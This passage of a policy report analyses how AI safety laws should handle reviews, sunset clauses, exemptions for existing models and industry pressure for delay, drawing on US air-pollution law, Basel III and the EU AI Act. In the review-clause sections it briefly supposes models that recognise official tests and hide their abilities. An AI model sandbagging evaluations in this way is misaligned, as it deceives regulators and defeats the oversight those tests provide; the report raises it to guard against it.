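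The instructions could still lead the department to recommend the wrong change. It has to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier". As leading developers use more computation, the obvious update is to raise the threshold above 10^26 operations. That would exempt some older kinds of model, even if they were still dangerous. The California Legislature warned in *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. The department should therefore also have to assess how dangerous models would be if a change exempted them.

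SB 53 also requires each large developer to review its own safety framework at least once a year and to comply with what the framework says. If the developer weakens its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It can therefore loosen part of its own legal duty almost at once, while the state would have to pass a law to tighten the duty again.

### From new evidence to a changed duty

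The next table shows the number of months from new evidence, or from an official decision to act on it, to a change in the law. The ranges for AI laws are estimates.

| Change | Start of the count | Months |
|---|---|---|
| California removes its early electric car quotas | Experts' report, December 1995 | About 3.5, to the board's vote |
| UK adopts its net-zero target | UN climate report, October 2018 | Nearly 9 |
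| EPA weakens its car standards | Finding that they were inappropriate, April 2018 | 24 |
| EPA tightens its soot limit | Decision to reconsider it, June 2021 | 32 |
| EU adds a high-risk use in an area already on the list | New evidence | 7–19 |
| EU prohibits another practice | New evidence | 12–24 or more |
| California changes a definition in SB 53 | New evidence | 12–24 |

The lower EU figure for a new high-risk use includes four months for drafting and consultation and three months for objections from Parliament or the Council. The higher figure adds a year of waiting for the next check. A new prohibition requires an amendment to the Act. The 2026 amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, and its ban on "nudification" apps started four months later. The original AI Act took more than three years.

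In California, an ordinary law passed in one year takes effect the following January. Evidence that appears in December 2026, in time for the department's first report, could change a definition by January 2028. If the evidence appears a month later and legislators wait for the next report, the change would start in January 2029. Legislators may act without waiting for a report, and a two-thirds vote can put a law into effect immediately, but the review clause doesn't make them act faster.

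These delays are long compared with progress in AI. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 28 points in 24 months. The EPA figures also leave out the time it takes to implement a new limit. After tightening the soot limit, EPA had two years to identify the areas that exceeded it. Jenner & Block report that EPA missed this deadline and that several groups sued in April 2026.

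### Clauses that may only tighten

A *one-way clause* lets a review make a duty stricter but never weaker. Section 606, which lets the US bring forward end dates for ozone-depleting chemicals, works this way. So does US law on household appliances, which requires the Department of Energy to review each efficiency standard at least every six years and forbids the department from weakening any of them.

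One-way clauses give companies a reason to invest in compliance, because they can't expect the next review to cancel the duty. They also reduce the benefit of lobbying the regulator for leniency. And they make it safer for supporters of a rule to demand an overdue review, which could have prevented the stand-off over US air quality.

Some dangers prove smaller than expected. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health banned some genetic engineering experiments in the research it funded and required special laboratories for others. Later research suggested that most of the experiments were much less risky than scientists had feared, and the agency relaxed its rules in stages from the late 1970s. Under a review clause that only allowed tightening, it would have had to keep restrictions that slowed useful research for little benefit. Rules can also be useless when the danger is real. If every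 model learns to recognise an official test and hide its abilities, companies should be able to stop running that test.

Legislators may also start with a weaker duty if they know they can't relax it later. Suppose a strict duty costs $8 million a month more than a mild one and, if the danger is real, prevents $30 million more harm a month. Assume there is a 30% chance the danger is real, a review after one year will show whether it is, and the law lasts five years.

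In the first year the strict duty gains, on average,

0.3 × $30 million − $8 million = $1 million a month.

It is therefore worth starting with the strict duty if the review can relax it. Under a one-way clause, there is a 70% chance of paying the extra $8 million for four more years without any benefit. The expected waste is

0.7 × $8 million × 48 = about $269 million,

which is far more than the $12 million gained in the first year. Legislators would do better to start with the mild duty, leaving people less protected for a year.

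The best choice changes if the review is unreliable and the harm is larger. A review might sometimes relax a duty that is still needed, perhaps because of political pressure. If the duty prevents $30 million of harm a month, mistaken relaxations would have to happen about 85% of the time before they cost more than being stuck with a useless duty. At $300 million a month, that threshold falls to about 6%. One-way clauses are therefore easiest to justify for duties against very large harms.

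Regulators may also find ways around a ban on loosening. In 2020 the Department of Energy created a separate class for fast dishwashers and exempted it from the existing limits. A legislature can instead allow loosening but require stronger evidence for it than for tightening. Changes that are hard to reverse, such as letting a developer publish a model's weights, should need the strongest evidence.

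### Laws that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It forces legislators to decide whether the law is still worthwhile, a decision they might otherwise avoid for years. It may also make a sceptical legislature more willing to pass the law.

The disadvantage is that opponents can end the rules just by preventing a vote to renew them. From 2007, US rules required high-risk chemical plants to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the law expired without anyone having to show that the danger had gone or that the rules didn't work.

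An AI safety duty could end the same way during an unrelated budget dispute. Sunset clauses are better suited to exemptions and to temporary emergency orders, which a regulator may issue with little evidence or consultation. If a small developer's exemption from audits expires after two years, the developer has to make the case for renewing it, and the duty applies if legislators do nothing.

Under the AI Act, the Commission's power to update parts of the law lasts for five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, which reverses the usual default. A drafter could use the same arrangement for a duty that the legislature wants to reconsider regularly but doesn't want to lose by accident.

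### A two-way clause for frontier duties

For a duty such as outside audits, an independent panel could review the evidence every six months, and whenever a serious incident occurs or a model's score rises much faster than expected. The panel would have 30 days to publish its advice, and the regulator would have 60 days to decide. Companies would then get 60 days' notice of an ordinary change. New evidence could change the duty in about five months if it triggered a review, or up to 11 months if it had to wait for the next scheduled one.

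The regulator could be allowed to tighten a duty when there is credible evidence that it leaves a serious danger uncovered. To loosen the duty, the regulator should have to show that something significant has changed since the last decision, and explain why low test scores don't simply reflect poor testing or models hiding their abilities. The legislature could also set a maximum and a minimum for what the duties require, so that the regulator can't turn an audit duty into a licensing system or cancel incident reporting.

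If the review is late or missed, the existing duty should not be relaxed, and any tightening already scheduled should go ahead. Anyone could ask a court to order the review. When the regulator doesn't respond to a recommendation to tighten a duty, its silence could count as approval only if the duty is cheap to comply with, as with petitions to bring a date forward.

Frequent reviews could recreate the uncertainty that California's carmakers and battery developers faced. The requirement for a significant change before duties can be loosened limits this uncertainty, as it did for the UK's carbon budget. For tightening, the law can set out the possible steps in advance, such as moving from yearly to six-monthly audits, so that companies know what to prepare for even if they don't know when those steps will take effect.

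## Deciding what applies to models and systems already in use

When a safety duty takes effect, some AI models and systems will already be in use. Legislators can apply the duty to them immediately, give them extra time or exempt them permanently. This choice can matter as much as the duty's start date. US air pollution law spared existing coal plants from its strict rules, and many of them were still burning coal four decades later.

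### Why legislators exempt what already exists

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) gives three reasons why US laws often regulate old equipment less strictly than new. Pollution controls usually cost less to build into a new plant than to add to an old one. Changing the rules after someone has invested seems unfair. Exemptions also make a law easier to pass, because the owners of existing plants, unlike those of future plants, can organise against it. Existing companies may also welcome strict rules for new plants, because those rules keep competitors out.

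The legal economist Steven Shavell argues that past investment can justify grandfathering in some cases. Suppose a filter costs $10 million to build into a new factory and $30 million to add to an old one. In either case, it prevents $5 million of harm a year. If the old factory will close in three years, adding the filter prevents only $15 million of harm, so an exemption is sensible. If the factory will run for 20 years, the filter prevents $100 million of harm and is well worth its cost. But an exemption gives the owner a reason to keep the factory open longer than planned.

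Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues generally against such relief. Governments don't normally protect companies from the risk that customers or competitors will ruin an investment, and Kaplow thinks the risk of a new law is similar in many respects. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, sums up the argument as two points, that relief weakens a company's incentive to prepare for good laws before they pass and that companies can insure themselves against the risk of change. An AI developer that expects an exemption, for example, has less reason to keep records of its training data.

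The first point is stronger than the second for AI. A small company would struggle to insure against the cost of a future AI law. Kaplow's argument also depends on the new rule being good, which is less certain for early AI duties than for a well-tested pollution limit.

Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, object mainly to exemptions without significant limits. They argue that these give owners bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them. A company that invested under the old rules may deserve time to recover its money, but that doesn't justify a permanent exemption.

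### How old coal plants stayed open

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national emission standards for new power plants but not for existing ones. In 1977 Congress added *New Source Review*, a permit process that in effect required large new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, according to the working paper *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). Legislators expected the older plants to close after about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

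Some of them might have lasted that long anyway. The published version of the research, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), compared exempt boilers with covered ones and allowed for differences in state rules. It found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. The exemption also added about 1,150 operating hours a year, or about 48 days of continuous running. By the paper's rough estimate, the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

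These figures imply that about 4% of boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, but only 1.6% did with it. If those rates stayed constant, 62% of exempt boilers would still be in use after 30 years, compared with 29% without the exemption.

Earlier research was less clear about pollution. A 1993 study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants kept old ones running longer but did not significantly raise total emissions. The newer study by Bialek and colleagues has the advantage of detailed data on state rules, which also limited pollution from many exempt plants. It found that the exemption distorted owners' decisions less where state rules were strict.

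Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, argues that Congress in 1970 expected states to clean up existing plants under plans for meeting national air quality limits, and to close plants that failed to do what was needed. Congress set separate standards for new plants so that areas with clean air could not lure industry away from dirtier ones. Oren therefore disputes the common view that exempting existing plants from those standards was simply a mistake, but accepts that the old plants ran much longer than expected, partly because EPA failed to make good use of its other powers. A drafter who exempts existing AI because another law covers the same danger should therefore check whether anyone enforces that law.

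### When an upgrade ends the exemption

Under New Source Review, a plant lost its exemption if its owner made a "major modification", but routine maintenance did not count. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes how hard it was to tell the two apart. In 1999 the Justice Department sued seven power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. The companies said they were stunned because they had considered such work routine.

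A strict test can also penalize improvements. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would use less fuel and break down less often. EPA ruled the replacement a major modification. To avoid installing new pollution controls, the company agreed to limit the plant's output to its previous level.

EPA then widened the exemption with a 2003 rule that treated replacement work as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. Under that rule, an owner could have rebuilt most of a plant in stages without losing the exemption. A federal court struck the rule down in 2006.

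*Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that tougher enforcement reduced investment in plants that risked losing their exemption, as the power companies had argued, but had no discernible effect on emissions. Nash and Revesz add that a looser test also has mixed effects, because it allows some useful upgrades that owners would otherwise avoid but discourages some that they would have made without it.

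### Rushing to beat the date

Exemptions also change what companies do before a rule starts. From January 2007, new diesel engines for heavy trucks in the United States had to meet much stricter pollution limits, which added thousands of dollars to the price of a truck. Trucks with older engines could stay on the road. The economists Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins found that truck sales jumped in the months before the standards took effect and fell by a similar amount afterwards.

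The matching slump suggests that buyers mostly bought their trucks a few months early. But each early purchase put a dirtier engine on the road for the many years that a truck lasts.

### Exemptions that shrink or expire

Bank supervisors phased out older forms of capital without giving banks a reason to issue more of them before the rules took effect. Basel III disqualified many securities that banks had counted as capital but that had absorbed losses poorly in the financial crisis. In 2013 banks could still count up to 90% of the amount outstanding at the start of that year, and the limit fell by 10 percentage points a year until it reached zero in 2022. Only securities issued before 12 September 2010, the day supervisors announced the arrangement, qualified for this relief.

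The EU's Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016, made insurers value their promises to customers more strictly. Insurers could ask their supervisor to spread the effect on older contracts over 16 years, with the relief shrinking to zero by January 2032. The period is long because life insurance and pension contracts can last for decades. Insurers that use the relief must publish what their finances would look like without it, so investors can see how much each insurer depends on it.

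Sixteen years would be far too long for AI, but an exemption that shrinks over 12 months could work. Companies would have to start adapting early, and they would not all lose the exemption on the same day.

An exemption with a fixed end date can fail if nobody is ready when it ends. The EU originally gave manufacturers of medical devices approved under its old rules until May 2024 to obtain new certificates. The bodies that issue them could not keep up, and hospitals faced shortages, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The extension was reasonable, and it covered only devices whose manufacturers applied for a new certificate by the original deadline and did not significantly change the device's design or purpose in the meantime.

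### What the AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act's *Article 111* treats different kinds of existing AI in very different ways.

| AI already in use | On the market or in use before | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited systems | – | No exemption |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
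| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of large EU databases, such as those for border control | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |

The official text of the European Union's 2026 amendment keeps the deadline for public authorities at 2 August 2030, as in the original Act. Because the main start dates moved but this deadline did not, the extra time for existing public-sector systems in sensitive uses fell from 48 months to 32. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) gives the deadline as 31 December 2030, but that date applies to the large EU databases.

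For a private company's hiring software, the exemption has no end date. Under the 2026 amendment, once a company has lawfully put a single unit on the market, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A company could sell its software to one employer in November 2027 and to 500 more in 2030, all outside the high-risk rules, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A competitor that launches similar software in January 2028 would have to comply from the start.

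Postponing the duties enlarged this exemption. Hiring software first sold between 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027 would have had to comply under the original Act, but can now stay exempt. For AI in regulated products, the change appears to be even larger. The original text exempted only systems marketed before 2 August 2026, although the duties for these products were due to start a year later. The new cut-off and start date are both 2 August 2028, so the cut-off moved by 24 months and the start date by 12.

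Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, because those systems carry the most duties. This is plausible, but there is no good evidence yet of how many companies will launch early. One earlier cut-off seems to have had little effect on a leading developer. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to get the extra two years that older general-purpose models had to comply. However, the duties on general-purpose models were lighter than those on high-risk systems, and fines were still a year away.

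Other laws still protect people from exempt systems. An employer that uses hiring software to discriminate breaks EU equality law regardless of when the software was launched. But a rejected applicant may never learn that the software was biased, and the AI Act's testing and record-keeping duties were meant to help with that problem.

The EU could have postponed the duties without enlarging the exemption, by leaving the cut-off at 2 August 2026. A company launching hiring software in October 2026 would then have had 14 months to prepare and would have known from the start that it had to comply. Basel III similarly tied relief to the date of the supervisors' announcement.

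### Where AI differs from boilers

Developers replace leading AI models within months, while a coal boiler can run for 50 years. An exemption for a model may matter little after a year or two, because most customers will have switched to newer ones. A new power plant sells the same electricity as an old one, but a new model can often do things that its predecessor can't, so developers have a strong commercial reason to replace an exempt model even if the new one has to meet stricter rules.

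This is less true of AI built into other products. A hospital may use the same scanner for ten years, and an employer may keep its hiring software until the contract ends. The coal evidence is a better guide to these systems than to chatbots.

An AI system can also be cheaper to change than a power plant. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can add monitoring or restrict dangerous uses for every customer on the same day. Some duties cost little more for an old model than for a new one. Reporting an incident, for example, takes the same work however old the model is. An old model's weights also need protection for as long as someone could misuse them.

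Other duties are much harder to meet once a model is in use. A developer may not have kept full records of the data it used years ago, and removing unlawfully copied text from a trained model may be impossible without retraining it. The Commission's guidelines allow for this in older general-purpose models. They don't require retraining where it is impossible or disproportionately hard, but developers must disclose and justify the gaps. Exempting a company only from the part of a duty it can't meet is easier to defend than exempting it from the whole duty.

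Models that anyone can download are the hardest case, because ending an exemption doesn't remove the copies people already have. Regulators could still require the developer to warn users about dangers it discovers and to stop distributing the model from its own website. They could also place duties on large companies that host the model for others. Legislators have a good reason to set the exemption cut-off for these models at the date they propose the law, so that companies can't qualify by rushing to publish.

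### Deciding when an old model has become a new one

A modification test would be harder to apply to AI than it was to power plants, and it would matter more often because developers update models and systems constantly.

A high-risk system that the AI Act already covers needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), such modifications include a change in the system's intended purpose, or an unplanned change that affects whether it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the company planned for in its first assessment don't count, so some systems can keep learning after release without a new assessment.

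Under the Act's preamble, the "significant changes" that end an exemption mean much the same thing. But an exempt system may never have had a first assessment, so there may be no list of planned changes to compare an update with. The EU's machinery rules provide a more useful test. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that these rules treat an unplanned change as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. With that test, a regulator can ask whether hiring software has become riskier without knowing what the company planned years earlier.

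The Commission's guidelines generally treat everything a developer builds on the same large initial training run as one general-purpose model. They also count offering a model to other companies' software over the internet as placing it on the market, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A developer that first offered a model this way in July 2025 could therefore improve it repeatedly and perhaps still have until August 2027 to comply.

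If another company modifies the model, the guidelines suggest that it takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For an original trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, that is 3 × 10^25, three times the Act's compute threshold. Yet removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that much computation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that the guidelines don't clearly define what a model is, which leaves doubt about whether some modified models are regulated.

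Small updates can also add up. Suppose an exemption ends when an update improves a model's score on a hacking test by more than 10%. A developer could keep the exemption while releasing 12 monthly updates that each raise the score by 5%, or about 80% in total. The law should therefore compare each update with the version that was on the market at the cut-off date.

Drafters also need to avoid repeating the Detroit Edison problem. Suppose an upgrade would make hiring software less biased and earn the company an extra €100,000 a month, but would end the software's exemption. Complying would cost €900,000 at the start and €50,000 a month afterwards. The upgrade would take 18 months to pay for itself, so a company that expects to replace the software within a year would not make it.

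The law can exempt security repairs and changes that only reduce risk. The company should have to keep test results from before and after each change, because otherwise a developer could describe almost any update as a safety improvement. An end date for the existing software's exemption also helps. If that exemption will expire in a year anyway, the company can't avoid the €900,000 by skipping the upgrade, unless it withdraws the software first.

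### Four rules for existing AI

The next table compares four ways to treat existing AI. It assumes that complying costs a company €50,000 a month and that the company will sell its product for five years after the duty starts. The second column shows how much the company saves by launching just before the cut-off instead of just after it.

| Rule | Saving from launching early | Suits | Main risk |
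|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | None | Prohibitions, incident reporting, basic security | Companies withdraw useful products that they can't adapt in time |
| Exemption ends after 12 months | €600,000 | Testing and audits of models that the developer still controls | Many companies need assessors at the same time |
| Exemption shrinks evenly to zero over 12 months | €300,000 | Products with many customers or several separate duties | The rules are harder to follow and enforce |
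| Exemption ends when the product is modified | €3 million if the product never changes; €1.2 million if it changes after two years | Equipment that will soon wear out and is costly to adapt | Companies avoid upgrades or argue about what counts as one |

The last rule gives companies by far the strongest reason to rush, and the AI Act uses it for most high-risk systems. Adding it to an end date could still be useful, since a model that gains a dangerous ability should not stay exempt for the rest of the year.

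An exemption for existing AI systems can also shrink over time, although AI has no obvious equivalent of counting 10% less of a security each year. The provider of an existing hiring system could keep serving its current customers but have to comply before taking on new ones. The duties could also start one at a time, with record-keeping in the first month, bias tests in the sixth and an outside assessment in the twelfth. If assessors can't keep up, the regulator could extend the assessment deadline for companies that applied on time, as the EU did for medical devices.

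Legislators can also reward companies for adapting early. Stavins notes that US rules on nitrogen oxides in the 1990s set a less strict standard for plants that complied ahead of time. An AI law should be more careful about weakening the standard itself, but it could postpone a company's next full assessment by six months if the company brings an old system into compliance six months early.

Few of the reasons for a long exemption apply to frontier models. Their developers are mostly large companies, control the models they run on their own servers, and replace them often. They could report incidents and protect weights from the first day, and have six to 12 months to test older models they still offer. A developer that withdraws an old model could skip the tests, since nobody would be using it. It should still have to protect or delete the stored weights, because a thief could put the model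 back into use.

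## Withstanding pressure for delay without ignoring good reasons for it

Companies can keep asking for more time until the day a duty starts, and they often get it. The first strict US car emission limits, the last part of Basel III and the EU's high-risk AI duties were all postponed after companies pressed for delay. Some of the companies' reasons were good, so drafters need a way to grant sound requests without rewarding companies that failed to prepare.

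### Why a distant date invites lobbying

Suppose a duty costs each of 20 companies €2 million a month and prevents €60 million of harm a month, spread over 450 million people. Postponing it for a year saves each company €24 million and costs each resident €1.60, for a net loss to society of €240 million. Even so, a company will spend a few million on lobbyists for a reasonable chance of delay, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over €1.60. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

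Setting a distant start date for a duty gives companies more chances to get it postponed. An election or a recession may come before the duty starts, and companies need to succeed only once. Companies that have already paid to comply have reason to oppose a postponement, because it mainly helps their slower rivals, but few will have spent much by then.

Expecting a delay can also produce the unreadiness that later justifies it. Suppose preparing on time costs a company €10 million, which it would save if the legislature postponed the duty and then dropped it. Being caught unprepared would cost €30 million in rushed work and fines. If *p* is the chance of a reprieve, waiting is cheaper on average when

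30 × (1 − p) < 10,

which means when *p* is above two thirds. If fines are low and being unprepared costs only €15 million, waiting pays once *p* is above one third. When most companies wait, the legislature ends up facing an industry that really can't comply.

A particular request for delay may still be justified. Companies often know better than anyone else whether they can meet a deadline, and they have a reason to say so when they can't.

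### How US carmakers won more time

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90% in 1975 models and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% in 1976 models. Congress expected requests for delay and set strict terms for them. A carmaker could apply for a single one-year suspension, but had to show that effective technology was not available. EPA also had to find that the company had tried in good faith and that a suspension was essential to the public interest. If EPA granted the suspension, it had to set interim limits as strict as available technology allowed.

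Congress had some reason to distrust the big carmakers. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting it.

In May 1972 EPA turned down requests for delay from five companies, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The court accepted that the companies had to prove their case, but held that once they had offered evidence, EPA had to show that its own more optimistic prediction was reliable.

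The judges also compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly refusing a suspension could shut down a major carmaker, while wrongly granting one would slightly delay cleaner air, since most cars on the road would be old ones. The start-date rule follows the same reasoning, and in this case *k* was high and *h* was low. For a frontier AI duty meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, the same comparison could favour refusing a suspension.

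The court also saw a problem because Ford seemed to be ahead of its rivals. If EPA refused to suspend the limits and then relaxed them because General Motors or Chrysler couldn't comply, Ford would have paid to meet a standard that EPA no longer enforced.

EPA granted the suspension in April 1973 and set interim limits for 1975 that were roughly 60% below 1970 levels nationwide and about 75% below them in California. A General Motors vice-president had warned in 1972 that fitting catalytic converters to all the company's 1975 cars might stop production completely. The company fitted them to nearly all of those cars, and production continued.

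EPA gave carmakers another year to meet the nitrogen oxide limit in July 1973. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo had made fuel economy urgent. In 1975 EPA postponed two of them because it feared that catalytic converters would cause sulphuric acid to build up in the air beside busy roads, though later tests found much less than expected. By August 1977 carmakers were about to build 1978 models that did not meet the legal limits. Congress gave them more time and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram per mile.

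| Pollutant | 1970 law's target, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year when the target applied nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, or 1983 for some engines |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

Some carmakers met the targets much earlier. In late 1972, Honda prototypes met the 1975 limits in EPA's tests without a catalytic converter. Detroit carmakers objected that the engine suited only small cars, so Honda adapted a large Chevrolet Impala, which also met the limits. A few prototypes don't prove that an industry can build ten million durable cars, so the first suspension was reasonable, especially with interim limits in place.

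The later delays are harder to defend. Emissions from Volvo's 1977 California models were below all three original targets, including the one for nitrogen oxides. Volvo was a small manufacturer, and its new type of converter used rhodium, a scarce metal. These were good reasons to give larger companies a few more years, but not to wait until 1994.

### How each delay of Basel III supported the next

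The last part of Basel III changes how banks calculate their risks. It includes new rules on *market risk*, the danger that the shares, bonds and derivatives a bank trades will lose value. Countries agreed to apply these rules from January 2022, then postponed them to 2023 because of the pandemic.

In 2023 US regulators proposed a version of the Basel III bank capital rules that would have raised capital requirements by 16% at the affected banks. Banks campaigned against it and bought television advertisements during football games. In 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a version with a 9% increase for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Regulators started again in March 2026. They expect the new version, together with changes to stress tests, to lower requirements modestly, as the law firm Debevoise (2026) explains.

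The new US Basel III proposal has no fixed start date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that banks' risk teams will struggle to get money and staff without one. In June, banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date.

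Other countries used the American delay as a reason for their own.

| When | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The EU moves its market-risk rules from 2025 to 2026 | The US has no rules or clear timetable |
| Summer 2024 | Canada delays some of its other Basel reforms | Competition, and delays elsewhere, including in Europe |
| September 2024 | The UK moves its Basel package from July 2025 to January 2026 | Banks' comments and other countries' timetables |
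| January 2025 | The UK moves it again, to January 2027 | Uncertainty about the US, competitiveness and growth |
| June 2025 | The EU moves its market-risk rules to 2027 | Further delays abroad |
| July 2025 | The UK proposes to delay part of its market-risk rules until 2028 | Uncertainty about other countries |
| June 2026 | The EU adopts a measure to cancel out capital increases until the end of 2029 | Delays and differences abroad, especially in the US |

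Investment Executive reported Canada's decision, and IFR, a financial news service, reported the UK's proposal to wait until 2028. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) gives the reasons for the EU's decisions.

The competition argument has some merit. Banks can easily sell trading services across borders, so strict rules in one country may push business to another without making the financial system safer. The EU also delayed only its market-risk rules, and its other Basel III rules started in January 2025 as planned. But Canada and Japan had already adopted the market-risk rules by mid-2024, so it was possible to adopt them without waiting for everyone else.

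This argument can also justify delay indefinitely, because every country can wait for the others. Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year* reports that Sam Woods, the Bank of England's deputy governor, warned in January 2025 against joining a "race to the bottom". Later that month, under government pressure to promote growth, the Bank announced its own one-year delay to the Basel rules.

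EU legislators tried to limit delay by letting the Commission postpone the market-risk rules for no more than two years. The Commission postponed them for the full two years, then used a separate power to adjust them for three more. If the new rules would raise a bank's requirement from €1 billion to €1.2 billion, the adjustment lets it multiply the new figure by about 0.83 and stay at €1 billion. Unless Parliament or the Council objects within a review period of up to six months, the banks that the rules were meant to strengthen won't need the extra capital until 2030, eight years after the original date.

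### The campaign to stop the clock on the AI Act

On 3 July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral asked the European Commission for a two-year pause, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). The pause would have covered the duties for general-purpose models, due a month later, and those for high-risk systems, due in 2026. The executives wanted enforcement to wait for practical standards and guidance, Silicon Canals reports.

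They had support from governments. Poland had already suggested a pause, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Polish idea drew on an earlier EU law that had "stopped the clock" on companies' sustainability duties.

The Commission at first refused a general grace period, and the duties for general-purpose models started on time. The executives eventually got a delay of 12 to 16 months, but only for the high-risk duties, whose standards were still missing. That result fits the evidence on readiness better than the blanket pause they had requested.

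Critics saw the Omnibus, the package containing this delay, as a victory for lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares companies' demands with the Commission's text. The technology association CCIA asked for a delay until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards became available. DigitalEurope, another industry association, wanted 12 months after the standards. The Commission proposed six or 12 months after confirming that such support was ready.

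Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl are campaign groups that oppose the Omnibus, and similar wording doesn't prove influence. The standards were late, and small businesses with far less lobbying power also wanted the dates tied to the standards. The Commission could have reached the same conclusion without hearing from large technology companies.

Some in industry asked for more than extra time. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed dropping it for systems whose providers judge them not to be high-risk. Companies don't need technical standards to fill in a registration form. The Council and Parliament's committees later restored a simplified registration duty in their negotiating positions. Meta wanted a pause to allow time for "meaningful reforms", which is a request to change the law.

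The two groups also found from the EU's transparency register that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Stieffatre, in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Meta alone spent €10 million a year. These totals cover lobbying on every digital law, including those on competition and online content, so nobody can tell from them how much companies spent on delaying the AI Act.

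Businesses disagreed about how much delay they needed, as well as about whether dates should be fixed or conditional. By 2026 CCIA had dropped its request to wait for the standards, while telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. In a European Commission consultation, small businesses asked for guidance and simpler compliance more than for changes to the law. A legislator who hears that "industry" needs a delay should ask which companies need it and what else would help them.

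Opponents of a change may have commercial interests too. According to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*, seven chief executives called for radical simplification of digital rules as the Omnibus talks resumed in spring 2026, while Germany's TÜV Association defended the AI Act's common approach to high-risk products. The association's members earn money by testing products.

### Colorado's law that never started

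Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in May 2024, requiring companies to take care that their AI did not discriminate, for example in hiring or lending. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

In August 2025, Colorado legislators met in a special session to revise the state's AI Act. Consumer advocates and a divided business lobby couldn't agree on changes, so the legislature moved the Act's effective date to 30 June 2026, LexBlog reports. The state had its own reason to wait, because officials estimated the Act would cost it between $2.5 million and $6 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

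A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's original AI law on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later and passed it within two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new start date. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking the company to court.

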